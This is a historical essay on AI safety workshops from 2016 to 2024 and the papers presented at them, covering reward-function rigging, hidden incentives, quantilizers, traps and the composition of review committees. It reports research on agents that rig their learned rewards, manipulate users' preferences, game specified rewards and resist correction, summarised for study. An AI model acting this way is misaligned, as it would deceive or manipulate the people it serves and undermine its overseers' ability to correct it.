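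Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build such a robot. He argued that a sensibly designed robot would treat the person's preference as a fact settled before the robot did anything, and the person's answer as evidence of that fact. The robot would then have no reason to force an answer, either because it knows it would learn nothing from a forced answer or because it doesn't realise its actions affect the answer.

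Taylor made the same point with numbers. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a man likes heroin, in which case giving it to him is worth 5, and a 60% chance that he doesn't, in which case it is worth −5. The expected value of giving it to him is −1. If what he says afterwards is 80% reliable whether or not he has had the drug, the AI gains no information by giving it to him, so it doesn't give it.

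Armstrong replied that an AI that wrongly assumed people were perfectly rational would take a forced statement at face value, and that he had not seen a decent proposal for how an AI should infer preferences from behaviour. Neither point refutes Christiano, because the first applies only to an AI with a bad model of people and the second is a complaint about missing work. But they shift the argument to whether programmers will manage to build the sensible design, which is harder to be confident about.

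### The version that reached IJCAI

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues returned to the problem more than three years after the workshop in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), which appeared in IJCAI's main track. In their running example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask first. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

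If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does:

E[R | policy 1] = E[R | policy 2], for any two policies

Here R is the reward function learnt at the end, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the example, asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the condition fails.

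Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father, even though taking the penalty is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will produce behaviour like this after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable one never will.

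Being unriggable is not enough, however. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can switch the rule to reward it if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

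The stronger requirement is that learning be uninfluenceable, meaning that the world alone settles what the right reward is and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about the world:

P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The child's learning meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either one then only reveals a fact. It doesn't meet the condition if each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, because the parents could then disagree, and the right career would depend on which of them the child asked.

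Tying any learning process to what would have happened without the agent makes it uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by doing this if it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of twelve squares, with money and a stethoscope as the two goals and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They compared an agent that believed the first parent it asked with one that went by what the mother would have said. When both parents would have said "doctor", the first agent never asked. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it went straight for the money and gave itself a score of 4.9. Its real score was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the other agent.

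The results are less informative when the parents' answers are independent. In that case, the first agent asked the father, who was nearer, and scored 2.45 against 5.0, but its score was lower only because the researchers had decided in advance that the mother was right.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Under their remedy, designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand to rule out manipulation, and give up some of the freedom to correct the agent later, which "Corrigibility" had set out to protect.

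### How much the workshop contributed

"Pitfalls" probably descends from the 2016 workshop paper, since it has the same first two authors and addresses the same problem, but Armstrong and colleagues do not cite that paper. They cite a 2017 forum post by Armstrong on the counterfactual method, and they thank Christiano and Taylor.

The forum discussion also contains much of the later theory. Christiano told Armstrong that learning is unbiased if the agent's expected beliefs stay the same under any sequence of actions, and that fixing the person's values before the agent first acts would guarantee this. These two conditions are close to the definitions of "unriggable" and "uninfluenceable". Armstrong answered that the first condition was too weak, because an AI could satisfy it by forcing someone to answer at random. The chess example illustrates the same objection.

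Taylor warned in the same discussion that it might be impossible to separate what people want from their irrationality, with any amount of data. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later published a paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, listed at NeurIPS 2018 in ML Anthology's *Armstrong, Stuart*. The workshop gave Armstrong and Leike an academic audience and a deadline, but the most useful criticism that can be traced came from the forum.

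### Was long-term safety becoming mainstream?

After NIPS 2017, Krakovna wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) that near-term safety was now mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Her best evidence was four main-conference papers on value alignment alone. Of the six papers she had highlighted in 2016, four were workshop papers.

Two of the papers addressed the difficulty of writing down a reward function. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained the agent on which clip they preferred, so that it could learn a backflip that nobody could demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the agent treat its written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. If the designer had never considered lava, the agent would be cautious about lava because the reward function didn't cover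 it. Krakovna worried that the agent might avoid anything new, even something valuable such as gold.

The Aligned AI programme is weaker evidence. Three of the invited speakers, Christiano, Leike and Owain Evans, were already working on alignment. Two of the three contributed talks in the schedule from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, on shifts in data and on safer classification, would have suited the reliability workshop just as well. The schedule lists only twelve poster presenters, some of whom may have shared a poster. It was easier for the organisers to invite speakers on alignment than to attract papers on it.

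Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a system), is the best evidence for the strategy of starting with reliability. At the 2016 workshop he spoke on adversarial examples and how to train against them. In 2017 he argued that an advanced agent might stumble on adversarial examples for its own reward function while looking for high scores. He said that making the agent uncertain about human preferences would not be enough, because such an example can make it arbitrarily confident in the wrong answer. A researcher who worked mainly on security had raised a serious objection to the approach that Hadfield-Menell and his advisers favoured.

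But some alignment research was already getting into the main conference without going through a workshop. The main programme at NIPS 2016 included a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person teaches a robot what to value. The first research talk at Aligned AI covered a paper on safely interrupting groups of agents that the main conference had already accepted.

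## May 2019: the Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR

The reliability workshops had mixed near-term and long-term safety without saying much about it. One declared aim of the Safe Machine Learning workshop, or SafeML, was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together, according to ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*. The workshop met in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. Krakovna (2019) recalls in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that around 100 people came, and that this was the first year ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics rather than a single track for workshop papers.

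### Three headings for two kinds of safety

The organisers divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance, following a scheme Ortega and colleagues published in 2018. Specification means defining a system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it.

The headings mixed near-term and long-term work. Specification covered reward hacking and fairness in lending and criminal justice. Assurance covered privacy, interpretability (working out how a system reaches its outputs) and interruptibility, which is close to the shutdown problem in "Corrigibility". A fairness researcher could submit a paper without taking a view on superintelligence, and would then attend the workshop alongside people who had one.

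An early call for papers, ICLR's *SafeML2019*, lists eight organisers. Silvia Chiappa, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang worked at DeepMind. Adrian Weller and Adrià Garriga-Alonso were at Cambridge, Andrew Trask at Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml at ETH Zürich. Weller had helped run all three reliability workshops.

In that early call, the organisers asked for abstracts of up to four pages that included the authors' names. They later switched to double-blind review and accepted papers of up to eight pages, though they still recommended four. The workshop had no formal proceedings, and authors could submit the same work elsewhere at the same time. Reviewers had three weeks between the final deadline and the decisions.

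Anonymous review probably helped Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, because reviewers could not see that she had no university position. It helped Ryan Carey less, because he had set out his paper's framework on the Alignment Forum earlier that year, and any reviewer who had read that post would have known the paper was his.

An alignment paper submitted to SafeML had a fair chance of reaching a reviewer who knew the earlier work. The workshop listed 44 people on its programme committee, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah, who all worked on alignment, and specialists in adversarial examples such as Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow. Leike and another committee member, Gillian Hadfield, also had papers accepted.

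### Five papers out of 35

Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna classed five as long-term safety or value alignment. The other 30 were on near-term safety:

| Topic | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Krakovna attributed the skew to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples. Her figures support this, as 14 of the 30 accepted near-term papers (47%) were on that topic. Reviewers therefore seem to have accepted these papers at about the same rate as other near-term work.

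We can't tell from the figures how reviewers treated alignment papers, because Krakovna does not report how many were submitted. The five they accepted could have been every alignment paper submitted, or one in three if there were 15. The file name of Carey's paper includes the number 40. If the organisers numbered submissions in order, they received at least 40 in total and accepted at most 88%, though the true rate could be far lower. Even a full count of submissions would leave out authors who didn't submit because they expected reviewers to be unreceptive.

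The choice of speakers is not much better as evidence. Each of the three areas had one invited talk and one contributed talk. David Krueger, who had helped to organise Aligned AI in 2017, presented an alignment paper in the contributed talk on specification. But few of the accepted papers were about specification, so his paper had much less competition for a talk than the 14 papers on adversarial examples had.

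The panels addressed the workshop's aim more directly. Panellists agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem, and they returned to the link Goodfellow had drawn in 2017 between adversarial examples and reward functions. Krakovna also records a caution that near-term and long-term problems may look similar but need different solutions. This is a serious difficulty for the idea of a joint workshop, because a fix that works well enough for today's systems may not be general enough for much more capable ones.

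### Changing the task instead of solving it

Krueger's talk was about a system that makes its job easier by changing the world. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. It could learn to wake the owner early, because a person who has just been woken is easier to predict.

The workshop version was *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the fullest account of the experiments in a later version, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system would score better by following it but the way it learns keeps it from doing so. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click cannot find out that it could score better by changing its users' tastes.

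They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards were:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent built to maximize only its current reward should therefore defect every time, and one that cooperates is responding to the hidden incentive to increase future rewards.

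Ordinary learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. A habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector −0.5, so the cooperators are kept and copied. The selection process therefore favors learners that behave as if they looked ahead, although no single learner does.

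Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, failed in three of five runs without any selection, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its training data mostly showed cooperation following cooperation and defection following defection, and its value estimates for the two moves were about equal.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When one learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer gives a learner an edge. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

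The remedy, context swapping, did not work well in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing people a type of article made them more interested in it, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but it also changed the users and their interests faster. Krakovna had written in 2019 that the paper showed how to avoid the behaviour, which looks too optimistic given the later version.

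The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how much real services change theirs. It does show that engineers can leave a system's objective unchanged, change only the training method, and get a system that manipulates its users more. The prisoner's dilemma test is tiny because a large system that fails to exploit an incentive may not be capable enough yet.

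### Quantilizers and flawed rewards

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which imitate the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions instead of looking for the single best one. He altered three standard games so that the agent's stated reward differed from its true score:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the stated reward was how far right it was.
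- In Hopper, a simulated robot should hop forward and stay upright, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward.
- In Video Pinball, the stated reward was the game's own score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

The quantilizers learnt from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the stated reward.

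The reinforcement learning agent cheated in all three games. It parked on the right-hand hill in one, leaned over until it fell in another, and trapped the ball in the third. Quantilizers got a better true score than the agent in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where the successful version copied the top 1% of recordings, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

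These results do not match the theory. Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, where the unstated part of the reward is purely a penalty, but the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey points out that his quantilizers were approximations trained on a limited sample. The sample size may well have mattered, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games.

Carey's abstract nevertheless claims that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", and Krakovna repeated the claim in her report, writing that quantilizers had outperformed both alternatives in every game. Anyone who read the paper's results could have seen that this was wrong. Carey thanks his anonymous reviewers for improving the text, but either they missed the error or he left it in.

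His paper also has the line "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2019" at the top of every page, although it was a workshop paper. A reader with only the file would reasonably assume that it had been accepted to the main track.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Two of the other papers were about avoiding disasters. Kosoy (2019) approached the problem mathematically in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. She listed a MIRI email address, so her paper came from much the same circle as "Corrigibility".

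Her measure is regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got if it had known its environment from the start. An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the time it plans for, because its average regret per step then shrinks towards zero.

Traps make this impossible. Suppose action a earns 1 per step, while action b leads to a trap, a state that earns 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both. Most earlier theory either assumed that there were no traps or let the agent start again after each attempt, and neither assumption suits surgery or an expensive spacecraft.

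Kosoy's agent can instead hand a decision to an advisor, watch what the advisor does and learn from it. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave, and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it now thinks each one is.
2. For a fixed number of steps, it follows the best plan for that hypothesis.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would ever take that action in that situation according to every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates.
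4. It updates its beliefs as it goes, drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely, and picks again.

If T is roughly the number of steps the agent plans for, Kosoy proves that:

regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4)

the number of delegations grows in proportion to T^(1/4)

Ignoring constants, a plan of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 (10% of the total) and 10 delegations. A plan of 100 million steps gives a regret of 1 million (1%) and only 100 delegations, which a human advisor could manage.

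The regret bound grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so doubling the list of hypotheses nearly triples the bound, and a realistic list would be enormous. The proof also requires an advisor who takes the best action at least occasionally, which is a mild condition, and who never enters a trap, which most surgeons could not satisfy. The condition about traps matters most in the unfamiliar situations where people would want an AI's help.

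In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) let agents encounter dangers in a simulator and tested whether they would avoid the same dangers in environments they had never seen. One of their remedies resembles the catastrophe model that Zachary Lipton presented at the 2016 reliability workshop, and they cite his paper.

The first setting was a grid of 25 squares with one goal and one square of lava. A standard agent performed perfectly on its training grids but still walked into the lava on some new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Kenton and colleagues tried two fixes, and both reduced deaths. One averaged the outputs of nine separately trained agents. The other added a "blocker", a second model trained to recognise and block fatal moves. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the blocker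 reached the goal less often than the standard agent, probably because the blocker also blocked safe moves.

Similar methods did not help significantly in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava. Groups of five agents, trained on between 10 and 200 levels, died about as often as single agents. Kenton and colleagues suspect timing explains the difference. On the grid, the fatal move comes one step before death, whereas in CoinRun the agent has already jumped and can't save itself once it is over the lava.

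They had more success getting the agents to call for help. Death was more likely after the five agents disagreed about how well things were going, so disagreement could serve as an alarm. The alarm worked best one step before a death, which gives a human supervisor almost no time to react.

### A market for regulators

The fifth paper contained no machine learning. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a version they released after the workshop, Clark and Hadfield (2020) claim that governments can't regulate AI well by themselves because they lack the money, speed and engineers. Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete to find the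 cheapest and least burdensome way of achieving the outcomes, and would lose their licences if they failed to achieve them.

A regulator that needs customers might go easy on them. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of private oversight that failed. They propose that the government check results, which should be easier when it has to watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They accept that their proposal then depends on whether governments can and will do so.

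That is plausible for self-driving cars, because a government can count accidents. It is much harder to say what a government would count to check whether an advanced system had the goals its designers intended, and if the danger is a catastrophe, nobody can wait for accident figures. Clark and Hadfield also concede that the market may fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. The most powerful systems are the most likely to have so few builders.

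### What became of the five papers

None of the five papers seems to have reached a main track by October 2026. The workshop was an early public appearance for them, whereas "Corrigibility" was already public before its workshop. Kosoy and Kenton's team each posted their papers on arXiv in July 2019, Clark and Hadfield in January 2020, and Krueger's team in September 2020.

Krueger and his co-authors may have lost some credit because of the delay. They had begun work in the spring of 2018, and a reading group at Cambridge discussed the paper two days after the workshop, according to the University of Cambridge's *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019). But in February 2020 other researchers posted a paper on "performative prediction", which also deals with predictions that change what they predict, and academics took up that name. The arXiv entry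 for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) has only one version. The workshop gave the paper an audience, but it had no proceedings to establish a firm public claim to the idea.

Carey's paper also appears to have remained a workshop paper. Reward hacking, the problem it addressed, reached the NeurIPS main track in 2022, when Skalse, Howe and colleagues published what they called the first formal definition of it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a stated reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true one. Krueger co-wrote the paper, but it defines the problem rather than extending Carey's tests of a remedy, so it does not count as a conversion.

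At least some academics read Kosoy's theorem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), a paper on the dangers of exploration, cites it alongside work from the main conferences.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) soon took on a problem close to Kenton's, possibly independently, in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. They trained agents in simulators to estimate risk and then had them plan cautiously in a new and dangerous setting, which led to fewer failures than rival methods. Kenton, who was at Oxford in 2019, had by April 2020 written a DeepMind article on reward hacking, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), with two of the workshop's organisers. They may have met through the workshop, though in so small a field they could easily have met elsewhere.

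Clark and Hadfield's proposal was always more likely to end up in law and policy than at a machine learning conference. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops it at greater length, arguing that private regulators would learn from the people who work with AI every day and so notice risks beyond the few that are politically prominent. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, similarly has private organisations assess AI systems under a voluntary state scheme. But a sponsor quoted by the California State Senate traces the idea to the governor's expert panel on AI, and there is no clear evidence that it came from Clark and Hadfield.

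## 2019 to 2024: SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI

The group that ran the SafeAI and AISafety workshop series looked for common ground between alignment and safety engineering, the profession that judges whether aircraft, trains and medical devices are safe enough to use, whereas SafeML's organisers looked for it between near-term and long-term safety within machine learning. SafeAI met at AAAI five times, from Honolulu in January 2019 to Washington in February 2023. AISafety met at IJCAI six times, from Macao in August 2019 to Jeju, South Korea, in August 2024. None of the earlier workshops had met more than three times.

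### The organisers and their aim

Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST was listed first among the organisers of both series in 2019. Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also helped run both that year. Four others stayed for most of the period: Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, Xin Cynthia Chen of Hong Kong and later ETH Zürich, John McDermid of York, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. From 2022 Gabriel Pedroza, who worked at CEA LIST and then at the engineering software company ANSYS, was listed first.

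Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mallah were the workshops' link to research on existential risk. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) says the Cambridge centre co-organised the first SafeAI, and CSER also sponsored the first AISafety. The link later weakened. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped organise SafeAI in February 2022 but did not edit the AISafety volume that July. By 2024 Mallah was only on AISafety's steering committee, and the meeting's four organisers came from ANSYS, Liverpool, ETH Zürich and CEA LIST.

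AISafety's organisers made the case for joining the two fields in their first call for papers, on EasyChair's *AISafety 2019* page. They wrote that traditional safety engineering rests on assumptions that fail once learning systems act in the physical world with little supervision. They wanted to connect the faults of present systems with research on more capable ones, "up to and including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Their topics included certification and safety standards as well as corrigibility, reward hacking and human oversight of systems too complex to check step by step.

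The workshops also invited position papers of two to four pages and asked for "paradigm shift articles". Both were well suited to forum authors who had a new problem but no experiment.

Safety engineering and alignment research were still an awkward match. Safety engineers usually build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. So they want to know what the system is, where it will operate and which failures matter. An alignment paper may be about a machine that nobody has built and whose abilities nobody can specify. Asking its author for these details is useful up to a point, but some of them don't exist yet.

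The first SafeAI workshop leaned towards engineering. In its two keynotes, Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the American military research agency, spoke on assured autonomy, and Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke on ethically bounded AI. An IBM team won the best paper award for a method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a neural network. Only one session, "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety", had AGI in its title, and it contained two papers.

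### Criticism on paper and aloud

The rules changed little in six years. At least two committee members read each paper. Review was single-blind, but the organisers also accepted anonymised papers, so unknown authors could hide their lack of a university post. Decisions came 20 days after the final deadline for AISafety 2019, 17 days after it for SafeAI 2022 and 25 days after it for AISafety 2024.

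Single-blind review was more awkward when organisers submitted their own work. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh edited the first SafeAI volume and co-wrote one of its papers, a survey of safety-relevant AI characteristics. Espinoza and Pedroza each co-wrote a poster paper at SafeAI 2022. Unless these authors removed their names, the reviewers knew they were judging work by the people who had recruited them. The current NeurIPS rules would forbid all three submissions.

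The workshops' most unusual feature was a second round of criticism, in public. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, describe how it worked:

1. A session chair introduced three or four papers on related subjects.
2. Each author spoke for ten minutes.
3. A discussant gave a critical review of the session's papers.
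4. The authors, the discussant and the audience debated the papers together.

A discussant has to comment on the paper, whereas an author at a poster session may spend an hour explaining the basic idea to people who have not read it. The debate also let authors reply to criticism, which workshop reviews usually do not allow. This gave the format some of the merits of a good forum thread, with critics who were less likely to share the author's premises.

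In their opening slides for the second SafeAI, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, organisers Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that with so many perspectives in the room, anyone could probably criticise any paper harshly, because its authors had most likely missed something important. They asked people to be critical but constructive, and called on the field to be "voraciously interdisciplinary". Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) repeated the warning almost word for word in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, which suggests that the problem persisted.

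Discussants spoke too late to improve the published papers. Final versions for SafeAI 2022 were due on 15 December 2021, according to EasyChair's *SafeAI 2022* page, and the workshop opened on 28 February. The criticism may well have helped some authors with a later paper or an extended version.

### How selective they were

SafeAI received 44 to 48 submissions in each of the three years with known totals. In *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report slightly more submissions and a slightly higher acceptance rate than in 2021. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the numbers for AISafety 2024 in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*.

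| Workshop | Submitted | Full papers accepted | Accepted in any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2020 | 45 | 13 (29%) | 30 (67%) |
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 (29.5%) | 25 (57%) |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 (35%) | 28 (58%) |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 8 (73%) |

The remaining two SafeAI volumes contain 22 papers from 2019 and 26 from 2022. Authors could keep a paper out of the 2022 volume, so the workshop may have accepted more than 26 that year.

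SafeAI was less selective than the NeurIPS main track, even though its full-paper rate of 29.5% was close to the 24.5% at NeurIPS in 2025. Its committee could accept a weaker submission as a poster instead of rejecting it, and most of the 2021 posters also appeared in the proceedings as short papers. As a result, SafeAI published more than half of its submissions. Only the full papers passed a demanding filter, and the committee chose those from only a few dozen submissions.

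AISafety 2024 had four sessions to fill and only 11 submissions, so it could not be very selective. The committee accepted eight papers, two for each session. On EasyChair's *AISafety 2024* page, the organisers welcomed papers that IJCAI's main track had rejected and offered to consider the earlier reviews if authors sent them. An AISafety paper could therefore be either a main-track reject or an early draft of a paper later accepted there, so papers at these workshops were not necessarily a first step towards the main conference.

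The 2024 organisers also required authors to attend in person and allowed online talks only in special cases. SafeAI 2021 and 2022 had met entirely online because of the pandemic. A flight to Jeju was a serious obstacle for researchers without a travel budget, though it is unlikely to explain the whole shortage of papers.

### Who did the reviewing

A forum author would have recognised a few names on the SafeAI 2021 committee, including Stuart Russell; Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who had helped organise SafeML; and Roman Yampolskiy, who had contributed to the 2016 ethics workshop. Mark Nitzberg, also a member, came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the alignment group that Russell leads at Berkeley.

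They were a small minority. Espinoza and colleagues name 55 committee members, including all eight organisers. Many came from industry, including an Airbus subsidiary, Renault, NVIDIA, Intel and the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO. Several others worked at the Fraunhofer institutes in Germany, CEA LIST or Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

Suppose, generously, that ten of the 55 knew the alignment literature well. If the organisers had picked two reviewers for a paper at random, the chance that neither belonged to the ten would have been:

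(45/55) × (44/54) = 2/3

Workshop organisers normally try to match papers with suitable reviewers, so an alignment author's real odds were probably better than that. They were still worse than at SafeML, where several leading alignment researchers sat on a committee of 44.

Whether this was a drawback depends on what the author wanted from a review. A reviewer from Renault was much more likely than a forum reader to question an argument's premises. But the same reviewer might mark a paper down because it was no use for certifying cars, which has little to do with whether its argument was right.

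Russell and Yampolskiy still reviewed for SafeAI in 2023, but Krakovna was no longer listed. None of these three well-known alignment researchers was among AISafety's 41 reviewers in 2024. The two workshops belonged to different series, so this does not prove that anyone resigned. Brent Harrison, who had written about teaching values through stories for the 2016 ethics workshop, served on all three committees.

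AISafety 2024 had plenty of reviewers, with 41 for 11 papers. In the call for papers, the organisers promised two or three reviews per submission, or at most 33 in total. Unless they exceeded that, at least eight reviewers had no paper to review.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

"Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify", by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, was one of the 13 full papers at SafeAI 2021. It considered agents with limited rationality that can change themselves, a topic alignment researchers had discussed for years.

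Giving a perfectly rational agent the ability to change its own goals does not seem to put those goals at risk. The reasoning in "Corrigibility" implies that such an agent would resist correction by its programmers and would also have no reason to rewrite its goals itself.

Real agents make mistakes, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so that a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 of its full value. The agent is also slightly careless and will settle for any choice it values within 1 point of the best one.

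If it can't modify itself, it makes each decision afresh and is careless about only 1 point at that moment. At step 66, for instance, it would refuse to throw away 1,000 points, because an immediate loss counts in full.

Now let it rewrite itself at the start. One available change would turn it into an agent that throws away 1,000 points at step 66. Seen from the start, that loss counts for:

1,000 × 0.9^66 ≈ 0.96

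This is less than 1, so the careless agent may accept the change. By step 66, the original agent, which would have refused, no longer exists. Although the flaw in the careless agent's judgement is small and constant, the loss it might accept grows exponentially with delay, roughly tenfold every 22 steps: 10 points at step 22, 100 at step 44 and 1,000 at step 66.

The example is a worst case. The agent tolerates the bad change but doesn't seek it out, and it may never come across one. A designer could also make the agent hold decisions about its own code to a stricter standard than ordinary ones. But given the arithmetic, we can't go directly from "an ideal agent would protect its goals" to "a nearly ideal agent would nearly protect them".

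The subject suited SafeAI better than it would have suited most engineering meetings. A reviewer could check such an argument with pen and paper. The paper appeared with three others in a session on safe autonomous agents, which was about as close as the series came to a session on alignment. One of the three, by David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, also came from alignment research. It dealt with impact regularisers, penalties meant to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The other two dealt with agents that obey the law and agents with a human-like attitude to risk.

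### The falling share of alignment papers

Alignment had its best showing at the first SafeAI. By a generous count of the titles in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, an entry in an online index of computer science papers, six of the 22 concerned it:

- Peter Eckersley applied impossibility theorems to value alignment. According to his subtitle, "your AGI should not have a utility function", which recalls the suspicion in "Corrigibility" that utility maximisation itself may have to go.
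- Lê Nguyên Hoang wrote on making alignment robust from end to end.
- Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using virtualisation, or simulated surroundings, to make autonomous systems safe to interrupt. Their subject is close to the shutdown button.
- Gopal Sarma and colleagues looked to biological simulation and neuropsychology for help with AI safety.
- Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein dealt with the side effects of planning with a simplified model of the world.
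- Vahid Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Arslan Munir examined addictive behaviour in reinforcement learning agents.

A stricter reader might exclude the last two, because planning with simplified models is an old problem in robotics and addictive behaviour can be treated as an ordinary training failure.

The same generous standard gives much lower shares in later years:

| Workshop | Papers | On alignment |
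|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 22 | 6 (27%) |
| SafeAI 2021 | 24 | 3 (13%) |
| SafeAI 2022 | 26 | 2 (8%) |
| SafeAI 2023 | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| AISafety 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The third paper from 2021 was a poster on side effects that Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with John Burden. The two papers from 2022, listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, were one by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin on AI systems that manipulate people's behaviour and preferences, and another by Ashton on legal responsibility for side effects. In 2023 Russell and three co-authors presented a paper on learning a reward function from several teachers, and Saaduddin Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein presented one on using explanations to check and learn rewards.

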